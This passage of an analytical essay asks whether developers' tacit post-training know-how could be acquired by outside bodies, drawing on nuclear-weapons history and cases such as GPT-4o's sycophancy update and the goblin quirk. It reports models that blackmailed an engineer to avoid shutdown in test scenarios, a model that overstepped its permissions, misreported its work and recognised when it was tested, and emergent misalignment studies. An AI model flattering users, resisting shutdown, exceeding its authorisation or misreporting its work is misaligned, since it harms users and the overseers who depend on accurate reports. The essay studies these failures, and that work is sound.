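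Many designers had reason to stress the importance of judgement, because they opposed a complete ban on testing, which threatened their way of working. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have gained from claiming that the codes were enough. A more serious problem with the interviews is that nearly all of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, built so close to the limits of performance that small changes could ruin them. Simpler designs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the most demanding work but weaker evidence about what a newcomer needs for a basic result.

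### Whether a society could lose the knowledge

If some of the knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped for perhaps two generations and no new designers learned the skill, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Textbooks and diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to recreate the missing skills, which would take some of the work of inventing them the first time. Knowledge could also be lost without disarmament, for instance after a ban on testing.

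The qualifications are substantial. People would still know that the weapons had worked, and that knowledge alone saved later programmes from many dead ends. The civilian nuclear industry would preserve related skills, and some equipment that early teams had to invent can now be bought. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that their research doesn't rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) widens the idea from lost skill to the "unmaking" of a whole weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

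The sociologist Benjamin Sims objected in 2007 that the relevant knowledge spans many specialties and changes rather than vanishes. His term, "transactional knowledge", emphasizes what passes between specialists, while the uninvention argument tends to focus on what the designers know. The interviews partly support him. Machinists and assembly workers had skills of their own, and in the late 1980s the production plants sent Livermore 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking designers to judge whether a nick or scratch mattered.

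The period after the United States stopped testing also fits Sims's objection better than the idea that knowledge was simply lost. Gusterson (2005) describes designers who reorganised their work around simulated testing and tried to train newcomers to maintain devices that none of them could test. They had to reinterpret data from the 1950s and 1960s and design new experiments on ageing weapons. Some old judgement may well have disappeared, since newcomers could no longer check their predictions against a real explosion. But the designers were also acquiring knowledge that their predecessors had not needed.

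This suggests that craft knowledge in post-training may not be one thing that a developer has and an outside body lacks. A developer's skill in shaping a model's candour might combine the work of people who write example answers, build reward models, run the computers and study how users react. Universities and public bodies already have some of these specialists. An outside body would still have to get them to work together, which could be harder than finding them.

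### A slower programme, but still a programme

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Michael Aaron Dennis asks what tacit knowledge means for a government trying to stop another from getting nuclear weapons. He says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

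Dennis draws partly on MacKenzie, Spinardi and Gusterson, so these figures are not fully independent. The interviews in MacKenzie also give less consistent figures. One source thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One person estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from eighty at the peak around 1976, while another put the late-1980s number at about seventy. All the headcounts describe a very small group, but the figures come from recollection, and "fully trained" has no sharp boundary.

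The most direct American test of whether documents can replace experience came from the Livermore laboratory, which opened in California in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a nuclear weapon, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and the first explosion was too weak to destroy the tower that held the device. A third test the next year produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore first succeeded in March 1955.

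This episode suggests that beginners can't learn how to judge a new method from documents about an established one. It is weaker evidence that documents don't work without practice. Dennis treats missing skill as part of the explanation, but he also notes that Livermore deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and tried new materials and techniques. A team of veterans might have failed with the same idea. For an outside body, rerunning a developer's recipe may therefore be a different problem from changing it to instil different values.

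Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower", meaning that it delays a weapons programme but doesn't prevent it from succeeding. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a state with enough money, time and determination will be hard to stop. If the same is true of post-training, then the claim that no outside body could acquire the developers' advantage is wrong, though the developers would still have a lead that may matter a good deal in the meantime.

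Dennis also recalls that Polanyi cared about tacit knowledge because he feared, in the 1930s and 1940s, that governments would try to plan scientific research. Polanyi argued that a state could never possess knowledge so personal to its practitioners, and that scientists should therefore manage science. The argument from know-how has much the same structure, with companies in place of scientists. The weapons programmes count against this reasoning, because states did acquire the necessary skill by employing people and letting them practise.

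### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment, which ran at Livermore from 1964 to 1967, seems to show that outsiders need much less than Dennis's figures suggest. It tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could design a credible bomb from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group, has published declassified documents from the experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recent PhDs, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

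They avoided classified information and spoke to almost nobody about the problem. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that no expert's facial expression could give anything away. After about three person-years of work they had a design for a plutonium bomb. They had passed over a simpler type that they believed they could have finished much sooner. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

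This is strong evidence against the idea that only people trained by weapons designers can design a weapon. The physicists had no experienced designer to imitate, but unlike the original inventors, they knew that a bomb could work and had two decades of published research on related subjects.

But nobody built the device. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, and Frank agreed, but he was relying on judgement that they had not had time to acquire. A government with the same drawings but nobody like Frank to assess them would have had less reason for confidence. The project also assumed that the imaginary country had factories, workshops and a source of plutonium. A typical estimate for the reactor and processing plants was about $60 million, and running them would require several hundred people. MacKenzie and Spinardi's history suggests that many of the worst unexpected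 problems would have come at this stage.

The participants were not typical outsiders, either. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since Livermore had chosen people in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe a test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. The experts did not teach them how to design a weapon, but these results gave them much of what one hopes to get from experience. Nautilus takes the experiment to mean that fissile material, rather than scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. That seems fair for a basic design on paper, but it goes too far if know-how includes building the weapon.

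The early Livermore failures and the later success in the same laboratory are less contradictory than they look because the tasks were different. The 1953 team had abundant documents but attempted something new, and the result was tested in a real explosion. Dobson and Selden aimed for something that others had already done, and an expert judged their work on paper. Outsiders may do well at repeating known work, judged on paper, long before they can make something new that passes a real test.

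Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University argued in a 2013 lecture, according to Patel's summary, that analysts of biological weapons concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that programmes require. Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, an announcement of a talk on Vogel's book, describes cases in which social factors inside laboratories, organisations and politics shaped American assessments of the threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, the guest in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, has also stressed the difficulties that organisation and tacit knowledge create for such programmes. Counting experts can mislead if it ignores whether they have an institution in which they can work together.

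### How far the comparison with post-training holds

Much of the delay in the weapons programmes came from physical work. People had to refine metals, cast and machine parts, and inspect them by eye, and two weapons made to the same design could still differ. Post-training involves no such materials. A public institute with enough computers and exact copies of a developer's code, data and logs could rerun the recipe on the same base model and would probably get very similar behaviour, though randomness in training might prevent an exact match. So the years that Britain and the Soviet Union spent on their copies are probably a poor guide to how long such an institute would need.

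Inexpensive experiments also change how people can learn. Weapons designers got a few expensive results that each combined many causes, while post-trainers can train dozens of small models, change one choice at a time, save checkpoints and read the replies. Blank and colleagues, for example, swapped the labels on a set of preference pairs and measured how often the resulting model gave in. A newcomer who can run many experiments like that doesn't need all of an older colleague's intuition. Interpreting the results correctly may still take practice, since a model that gives the café owner better advice in ten test conversations might flatter her in another.

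Large runs are more like weapons tests, since even the moderate-sized Olmo 3.1 needed weeks of computing. A developer at the largest scale can't try every promising combination of data and rewards, so it has to choose which ones to run. Experience of earlier large runs should help with that choice, especially if results from small models don't always hold for big ones. An institute with an impressive small model would then be in roughly Dobson and Selden's position, with a credible design but no proof that it works at full scale. However, it would lack that proof because it lacked computers and access, so the developers' advantage depends on who has those resources.

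The physics of a bomb stays the same from one design to the next, but a new base model may respond differently to familiar data. Some of the developers' experience will therefore go out of date, which narrows the gap that an outsider has to close. But a single release of files would go out of date too. The designer who found his subject too dynamic for a textbook would probably have felt the same about post-training. An institute that wanted to keep up would need a team that kept training models.

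Of the findings on weapons programmes, Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge slows the work applies best to post-training. An institute without experienced staff should expect some wasted training runs and a few models with the wrong manner, but the history gives little reason to expect permanent failure. How much the delay matters depends on the institute's job. A two-year delay would be tolerable if it wanted to train one public model with carefully chosen values. But if it had to judge each new commercial model before release, the same delay could leave it unable to do so, because developers might have moved on to other methods by the time it was ready.

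Post-training, like weapons development, depends on organisations as well as individuals. If the institute hired one engineer from a developer, it would gain some of the skill, but it would also need colleagues who could challenge her choices and people who could build what she asked for. Likewise, if a developer broke up its post-training team and kept the files, its new staff would have to relearn some of what the old team knew, and they might not start far ahead of a well-equipped institute.

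The comparison is weakest on how to judge whether the result is good. Weapons designers could argue about measurements, but they broadly agreed on what a bomb was for, and they had military requirements to meet. People disagree about how blunt a model should be with the café owner, and being able to produce any degree of bluntness reliably doesn't show a team which degree is right. In the nuclear case too, knowing how to build a weapon didn't confer the authority to decide its purpose, which is why the political theorist Robert Dahl could treat nuclear experts as a problem for democracy.

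## What developers say about their craft, and what their failures show

In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who then led the company's post-training, whether skill at post-training would protect a company from its competitors (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). Schulman thought it would to some extent, because the operation is complex and takes many skilled people, with "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". His answer is direct testimony for step 2 of the argument from know-how, which holds that the foresight developers need is tacit.

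In the same answer, though, Schulman said competitors could get around this by training on another model's outputs or using that model as a judge to compare replies. He thought this would let smaller companies catch up "to a large extent". A company that copied a candid model this way would get the candour without learning how to adjust it. That might be enough for an outside body that liked the original model's manner, but not for one that wanted something different.

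Much of what Schulman said about the skill sounds less mysterious. When Patel asked what intuition the work takes, Schulman mentioned experience with every part of the process, curiosity, and a willingness to let experiments change one's mind. He also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car. The team added roughly 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things, and the correction spread to abilities that the examples never mentioned. A newcomer probably wouldn't have guessed that so few examples could be enough, but Schulman passed this on in a few sentences, even if the number would be different for another model.

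Schulman had a commercial interest in saying that OpenAI's work was hard to copy, which makes his remark about copying more credible than the one about tacit knowledge. His claim about tacit knowledge was also mainly about skills, since he was explaining how hard it is to build a model with all the functions people care about. For conflicts between users, app developers, OpenAI and everyone else, he pointed to the Model Spec, a written document with worked examples. He thought that reward models pick up preferences too subtle for an instruction manual, but he guessed that developers could distil a large collection of such preferences into a shorter document that mostly captures the ideas. He thought the document would still have to be fairly long to capture exactly what they want.

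Nathan Lambert's *Character training*, published in Interconnects in February 2025, comes closer to the subject of values. He wrote that developers improve most skills using detailed private tests, while character "remains more of an art". He thought the leading laboratories could make a model behave more consistently within a given character, but that nobody had settled how to build a chosen personality from scratch. By character he meant the manner of a response, not its content. His remark therefore applies to whether the café owner hears the bad news first or last, but not to whether she hears it at all, so it covers only part of what people mean by a model's values.

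OpenAI had just given GPT-4o a much chattier personality and documented almost none of the change. Lambert suggested that the company might be unable to measure the differences, might be moving too fast to write them down, or might fear that details would make the character easy to copy. If OpenAI couldn't measure the change, some of its knowledge may have been tacit, but it also had a poor understanding of what it had done. If it feared copying, it must have believed that others could learn what it knew from a written account, so its advantage would depend on secrecy.

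Lambert didn't know which explanation was right. He worked outside the companies he was describing and admitted that he wasn't sure how to do research on character training. So the word "art" partly reflects how the work looked to someone with no literature to read. In *Lecture 13* of his 2026 course, he describes more ordinary tasks, such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. He also suspects that all data work on a very good model will turn into character training, because every small trade-off affects how the model behaves. If so, developers can't leave the model's values to one specialist team, and whoever wants to set them needs some influence over the whole data mix.

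### Training from written principles

Anthropic relies more openly on a text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Its main author, Amanda Askell, leads the team that works on the model's personality. She explained the training process to two legal scholars in an interview for *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). For supervised training, a model writes conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, then receives the full text and works out how it should respond. For reinforcement learning, a model compares replies and judges which better fits the constitution, and its judgement supplies the reward signal.

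In the café owner's case, nobody has to write thousands of frank replies by hand. A model can generate conversations about doomed business plans and draft answers based on the passages about honesty, wellbeing and people's right to make their own choices. The text and the model's understanding of it replace much of what human writers and raters used to supply. Anthropic has published the text, so an outside body could rewrite a passage it disagrees with and try the same method with another capable model.

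Writing a text that trains well still takes judgement. Askell's example is a rule that a model should always give people in distress the same list of resources. Some people can't use those resources, and she worries that a model trained to list them anyway might come to follow simple rules in general, even when they don't help anyone. She says that explaining the aims and leaving more to the model's judgement seems to work better in practice. This is craft knowledge, but it is explicit, because she can state and explain it and others can test it.

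Askell doesn't claim that the document accounts for all, or even most, of the model's values. When the journalist Sigal Samuel asked whether it instils the intended values, Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science around this", and said that she often evaluates models holistically. Anthropic benefits if customers and regulators believe that a public document governs its product, so her caution deserves some weight.

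She also told Rozenshtein and Frazier that difficult decisions about Claude's behaviour often reach her after colleagues have consulted specialists. She favours having a few people weigh the trade-offs because a model shaped separately by many teams could end up with different values in different areas. This is an argument for coordination, which an outside body with a clear procedure could also provide. She suggested adding something like case law, a public collection of hard cases that explains how Claude should have reasoned and how it did. The collection would record some of her own judgement in a form that others could study.

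### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in this field began with an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. This one combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data and changes to how OpenAI used user feedback and to the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

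Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new signal based on it probably made the model more sycophantic too. The resulting model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

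OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the problem. The new model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old model seemed to like it. Nothing in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and some researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

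Some of the expert testers, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. These concerns did not reach OpenAI's decision-makers as an explicit warning about sycophancy. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a vague objection and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

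The testers apparently perceived something they couldn't fully state and no test had measured. This is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters in judging a model. But they perceived it by reading a finished model's replies, which is part of checking a model's values rather than training them. OpenAI does not report that anyone connected the odd tone with the thumbs-up signal or predicted the tone before training began. Ordinary users also noticed the problem within a weekend, though there were far more of them and they brought real troubles to their conversations.

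It would help to know how often such unease is a false alarm. Lambert (2025) writes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that slightly weird models are common in development and that it is hard to identify what is wrong with them. If a few testers had been uneasy before each of the earlier updates, and those updates had turned out fine, overruling the testers in April was more reasonable than it looks now. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all favourable, and thinks researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feeling.

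The episode also counts against step 1 as a description of what developers can do. ChatGPT's developers had more experience with its users than anyone else, but they still didn't foresee the behavioural shift. The knowledge that might have helped them was not especially tacit. Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy for years, and Lambert quotes Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. With thumbs-up ratings, the user does both. Schulman may have had the benefit of hindsight, but his remark is short and clear enough for any regulator to use.

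Some of Lambert's professional contacts believe that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because users complained. If they are right, we can learn about the company's motives from the case, but very little about its foresight. Lambert disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at several laboratories have told him that they aren't concerned with keeping users engaged. OpenAI's account can't settle the question, because a technical mistake is less embarrassing to admit than a deliberate attempt to hook users.

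Lambert concludes that this kind of training needs "a qualitative eye, deep intuition, and bold stances". Yet he also blames OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests, a fault that people can correct without special intuition. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests are explicit knowledge that OpenAI could share once it has written them, but the promise to listen to testers depends on their judgement, which the company can't fully write down.

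### An invented example of a tipping point

A small calculation shows how such a shift can happen. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a model can give the café owner a candid answer, which scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. The developer gives approval a weight of $w$ and the primary reward a weight of $1-w$, so the total scores are

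$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w)+0.3w = 0.8-0.5w,$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.5(1-w)+0.9w = 0.5+0.4w.$$

The two are equal when $w = 1/3$. Below that weight, training favours the candid answer, and above it the flattering one. More generally, if the candid answer leads by $p$ on the primary reward and the flattering answer leads by $a$ on approval, the tipping point is

$$w^* = \frac{p}{p+a}.$$

OpenAI's observation that every change looked harmless by itself is consistent with this. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.15, and the developer considers raising it to 0.30. A separate change to the training data also makes the primary reward more lenient, so the flattering answer scores 0.65 on it instead of 0.5.

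| Version | Weight on approval | Tipping point | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.725 | 0.560 |
| More weight on approval only | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| More lenient primary reward only | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Both changes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.725 |

The candid answer wins after either change alone but loses after both. A team that tested the changes one at a time and checked only which answer won would miss the problem. Either change alone cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.165 to less than 0.04, so a team that looked at the totals would have a reason to test the combination before releasing it.

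Anyone can learn the formula in a few minutes, but a developer also has to learn where the tipping point lies in real data, which varies between conversations. For example, people may reward flattery about a poem more than flattery about a pension. To estimate the tipping point, the developer could collect pairs of candid and flattering replies and score them with both reward models. An outside body that had those models could do the same, so this part of the knowledge is hard to get but not tacit.

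Experience could still help in two ways. Someone has to think of testing for flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no such test. The tipping point can also move during training, because the model starts to write replies that were not in the original sample, including some that exploit mistakes in the reward models. An engineer who has watched this happen may know which kinds of reply to look for. She could list them, but the list would need updating as methods and models changed.

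### Goblins and blackmail

Two developer accounts from 2026 trace a behaviour to a specific training choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff measured this only because user complaints that the model was overfamiliar had led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word.

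The rise didn't seem alarming until it got worse with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Investigators compared training outputs that mentioned creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins.

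Developers had applied that reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Developers then used some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for further supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

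The goblins were a harmless quirk of style, but the effect of rewarding warmth in one setting could plausibly spread in the same way and make the model gentler with the café owner than anyone intended. OpenAI's developers didn't foresee the goblins and needed several model generations to explain them. Their explanation rested on counting words and comparing scores, which an outsider with the same records could have done. It is also incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures.

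The other account concerns conduct that clearly involves values. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models, acting through software tools in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation, and they now think the second explanation is mostly right. Nearly all of the relevant safety data was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for chat assistants, but in the test scenarios the models apparently fell back on patterns from their original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

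The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly indirect. Kutasov and colleagues show that better safety data reduces the misbehaviour and that later reinforcement learning doesn't bring it back. This makes an accidental reward a less likely cause, but a fix can work without revealing what caused the problem.

Their attempts at a remedy are more informative about foresight. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such replies to about 1%. A set of conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The most important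 step in producing that set was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, since the rate was 19% without it.

Kutasov and colleagues describe several of these results as surprising, and they call trying many variants of a dataset one of the most important parts of the work. So even experienced people at a leading developer found out what worked by testing it. They published what they learned, including the order of the steps and what happened when they left one out. A public institute could start from those lessons instead of repeating the failed attempts, although the results come from Anthropic's tests on its own models and might not hold for other models.

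They also warn against training directly on situations like those in a test, a mistake an inexperienced team could easily make. This can produce an excellent score while leaving the model's conduct elsewhere largely unchanged. A regulator who judged models by a fixed public test could be misled this way, whether or not the developer meant to deceive anyone.

Developers choose which of their failures to publish, so these cases are not a fair sample. Developers can more easily release an amusing story about goblins than one that could get them sued. Explaining a behaviour after it appears is also much easier than predicting it, and neither account includes a forecast written down beforehand.

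### A model that OpenAI did not release

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI used internal test results to stop the release of a model planned for October. In those tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

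OpenAI acted on unfavourable results before the public had GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o. But the decision was easier this time. Nearly all of GPT-4o's measurements were good and only the testers' impressions were bad, whereas the internal evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra showed a problem when OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had entered outside systems without permission. The case supports the value of good tests more than the value of intuition.

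OpenAI's developers presumably did not set out to train a model that overstepped its permissions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had improved on "model laziness", including its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Neither news report traces the overstepping to a training choice. One guess is that training the model to persist also made it overstep, much as rewarding approval encourages flattery. To test this, an outside body would need access to the reward signals and to checkpoints from the training run.

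OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had known since September at the latest that honest reporting was a weak point. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

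## Experiments on predicting what training will do

OpenAI explained the goblins only after they had appeared. To test foresight, someone has to record people's forecasts before a training run and then compare them with what the trained model does.

A full test would compare experienced practitioners, informed outsiders and a naive baseline. The practitioners would predict the behaviour that a data mix or reward signal will produce. The outsiders, who could be people or language models, would make the same prediction from written material alone. The baseline would be a method that requires no understanding, such as a coin toss or a rule that always names the most common outcome. If practitioners do no better than the baseline, they have no craft knowledge of this kind. If they beat the baseline but the outsiders match them, the knowledge is explicit, because the outsiders got it by reading.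 The test would support a tacit advantage only if practitioners beat both the baseline and the outsiders.

Researchers could prepare pairs of data mixes and ask both post-trainers and people who have only read about post-training which mix in each pair will make a model franker with the café owner. Random guesses would be right half the time. Suppose the post-trainers scored 75%. If the readers scored 74%, a regulator could learn to predict about as well by reading. If the readers scored 55%, the post-trainers would know something that the readers had not learned from the documents.

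The outsiders need the practitioners' records of past runs. Otherwise, the practitioners might predict better only because developers had kept those records private. The baseline also has to suit the question. In one benchmark, training causes the problem in question about 22% of the time, so someone who always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time without any foresight.

### A result that surprised researchers

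The best-known surprise of this kind came in early 2025, when Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. "Emergent misalignment" now refers to cases in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave worse far outside that task.

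The effect was broad but inconsistent. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. Most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

Before publishing, the team checked whether researchers who did not know the findings would have expected them. These researchers read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes team member Owain Evans as saying that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans.

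Mixing in the real results was a good precaution against hindsight bias. After the announcement, a number of people on Twitter claimed they had expected the results all along, and the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering.

Still, Evans called this just "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. It measured surprise, not accuracy, and he described the participants as researchers in general, not people who post-train models for a living. He also said he knew of no earlier theory that predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, takes the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap" in understanding. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but an experienced post-trainer might have predicted the effect better.

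Later work produced explicit explanations for part of the surprise. One is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the sort of author who would produce them, then takes on that character everywhere. This fits the security-course result, since a teacher has an innocent reason to show bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the idea on one open model. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero when a pattern of internal activity linked to such a character was blocked throughout fine-tuning. Adding the pattern to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

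Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and notes that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, so a forecast could be right by one measure and wrong by another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a mature science that can predict when and why training will cause misbehaviour. This suggests they don't believe practitioners can already make such predictions by feel.

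### Researchers and models read the same data

The experiment closest to the full test comes from the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 small training sets, having already measured those effects themselves. Participants chose from eight behaviours, including talking as if it were the nineteenth century, resisting shutdown and becoming distressed under criticism. They saw ten training examples from each set and could open the full set of 150.

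Most of the sets caused several of the eight behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that a set caused. They also reported the results under their original rule, by which they accepted only the behaviour they had been studying in each set.

| Rule for a correct answer | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the set causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour under study | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

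The researchers beat chance by 13 points under one rule and 8 under the other, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide. So they probably had some foresight, but not much. They also seem to have known roughly when they were guessing, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only the text, did much better than the researchers. Some of its lead under the looser rule was luck. When it missed the behaviour under study, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which about two thirds of the sets happened to cause. The stricter rule gave no credit for those answers, and the model still beat the researchers by 36 points.

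This result counts less heavily against a tacit advantage than it would if the researchers were known to be experienced post-trainers. Ye and colleagues recruited 25 people and excluded four who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 21, 13 were PhD students, and the others included two postdocs, two master's students and an undergraduate. Nothing in this description suggests that any of them had trained a frontier model. They also spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction, while someone who had to approve a data mix could spend days on it.

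The sets were also unusually hard. Ye and colleagues chose them to cover a range of difficulty, and a quarter were sets that all three screening language models had gotten wrong. On those, the researchers scored only 5 points above chance, compared with 24 points on the sets that all three models got right. They might well score higher on a more ordinary data mix.

No forecaster could have been right every time, because the results of training vary from run to run. When Ye and colleagues retrained a model on 540 training sets from a later version of their collection, only 66% clearly produced the behaviour under study again. Many of the original effects were weak, so small random differences could push them below the threshold for a clear result.

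Ordinary-looking data can also have effects that developers don't expect. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that made the model less honest. Anthropic learned this after the model was in use, and the finding helped it improve the training of Opus 4.8. This is one case and may be exceptional, but it shows that a very experienced developer can miss a change in something as central as honesty.

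### Experience reduced to a formula

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, though without human forecasters. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 data sets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions per kind. In one sycophancy question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and one of the four possible replies is praise for the idea. A forecaster has to give the probability that fine-tuning will increase how often a particular model chooses such replies by more than harmless data would.

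The main measure is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Frontier models that only read a description and some of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, so forecasting themselves gave them no useful insight.

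Chen and colleagues then split the problem into four numbers and combined them in a formula:

$$P(\text{failure increases}) = \sigma\big(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often this kind of failure increased in past training runs, and $b$ is how often the model already shows it. A language model reads the data and rates how consistently the examples push toward this failure ($\gamma$), and $B$ is its highest rating for any of the 16 failures. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, and past cases determine the weights $w$.

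This formula scored 0.801 on data sets and stronger models not used to fit it. In a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol when simply asked. The improvement from adding past cases levelled off at about 1,000 cases. Each case is one combination of model, data set and failure, so a single fine-tuned model supplies several.

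The formula relies most on $B$, that is, on whether the data pushes strongly toward any kind of misconduct, even one that has little to do with the failure being forecast. An experienced researcher might have learned this over many training runs without ever putting it into words, but it can now be stated in a sentence. A regulator who had never trained a model could apply the formula to a company's data if the company shared the data.

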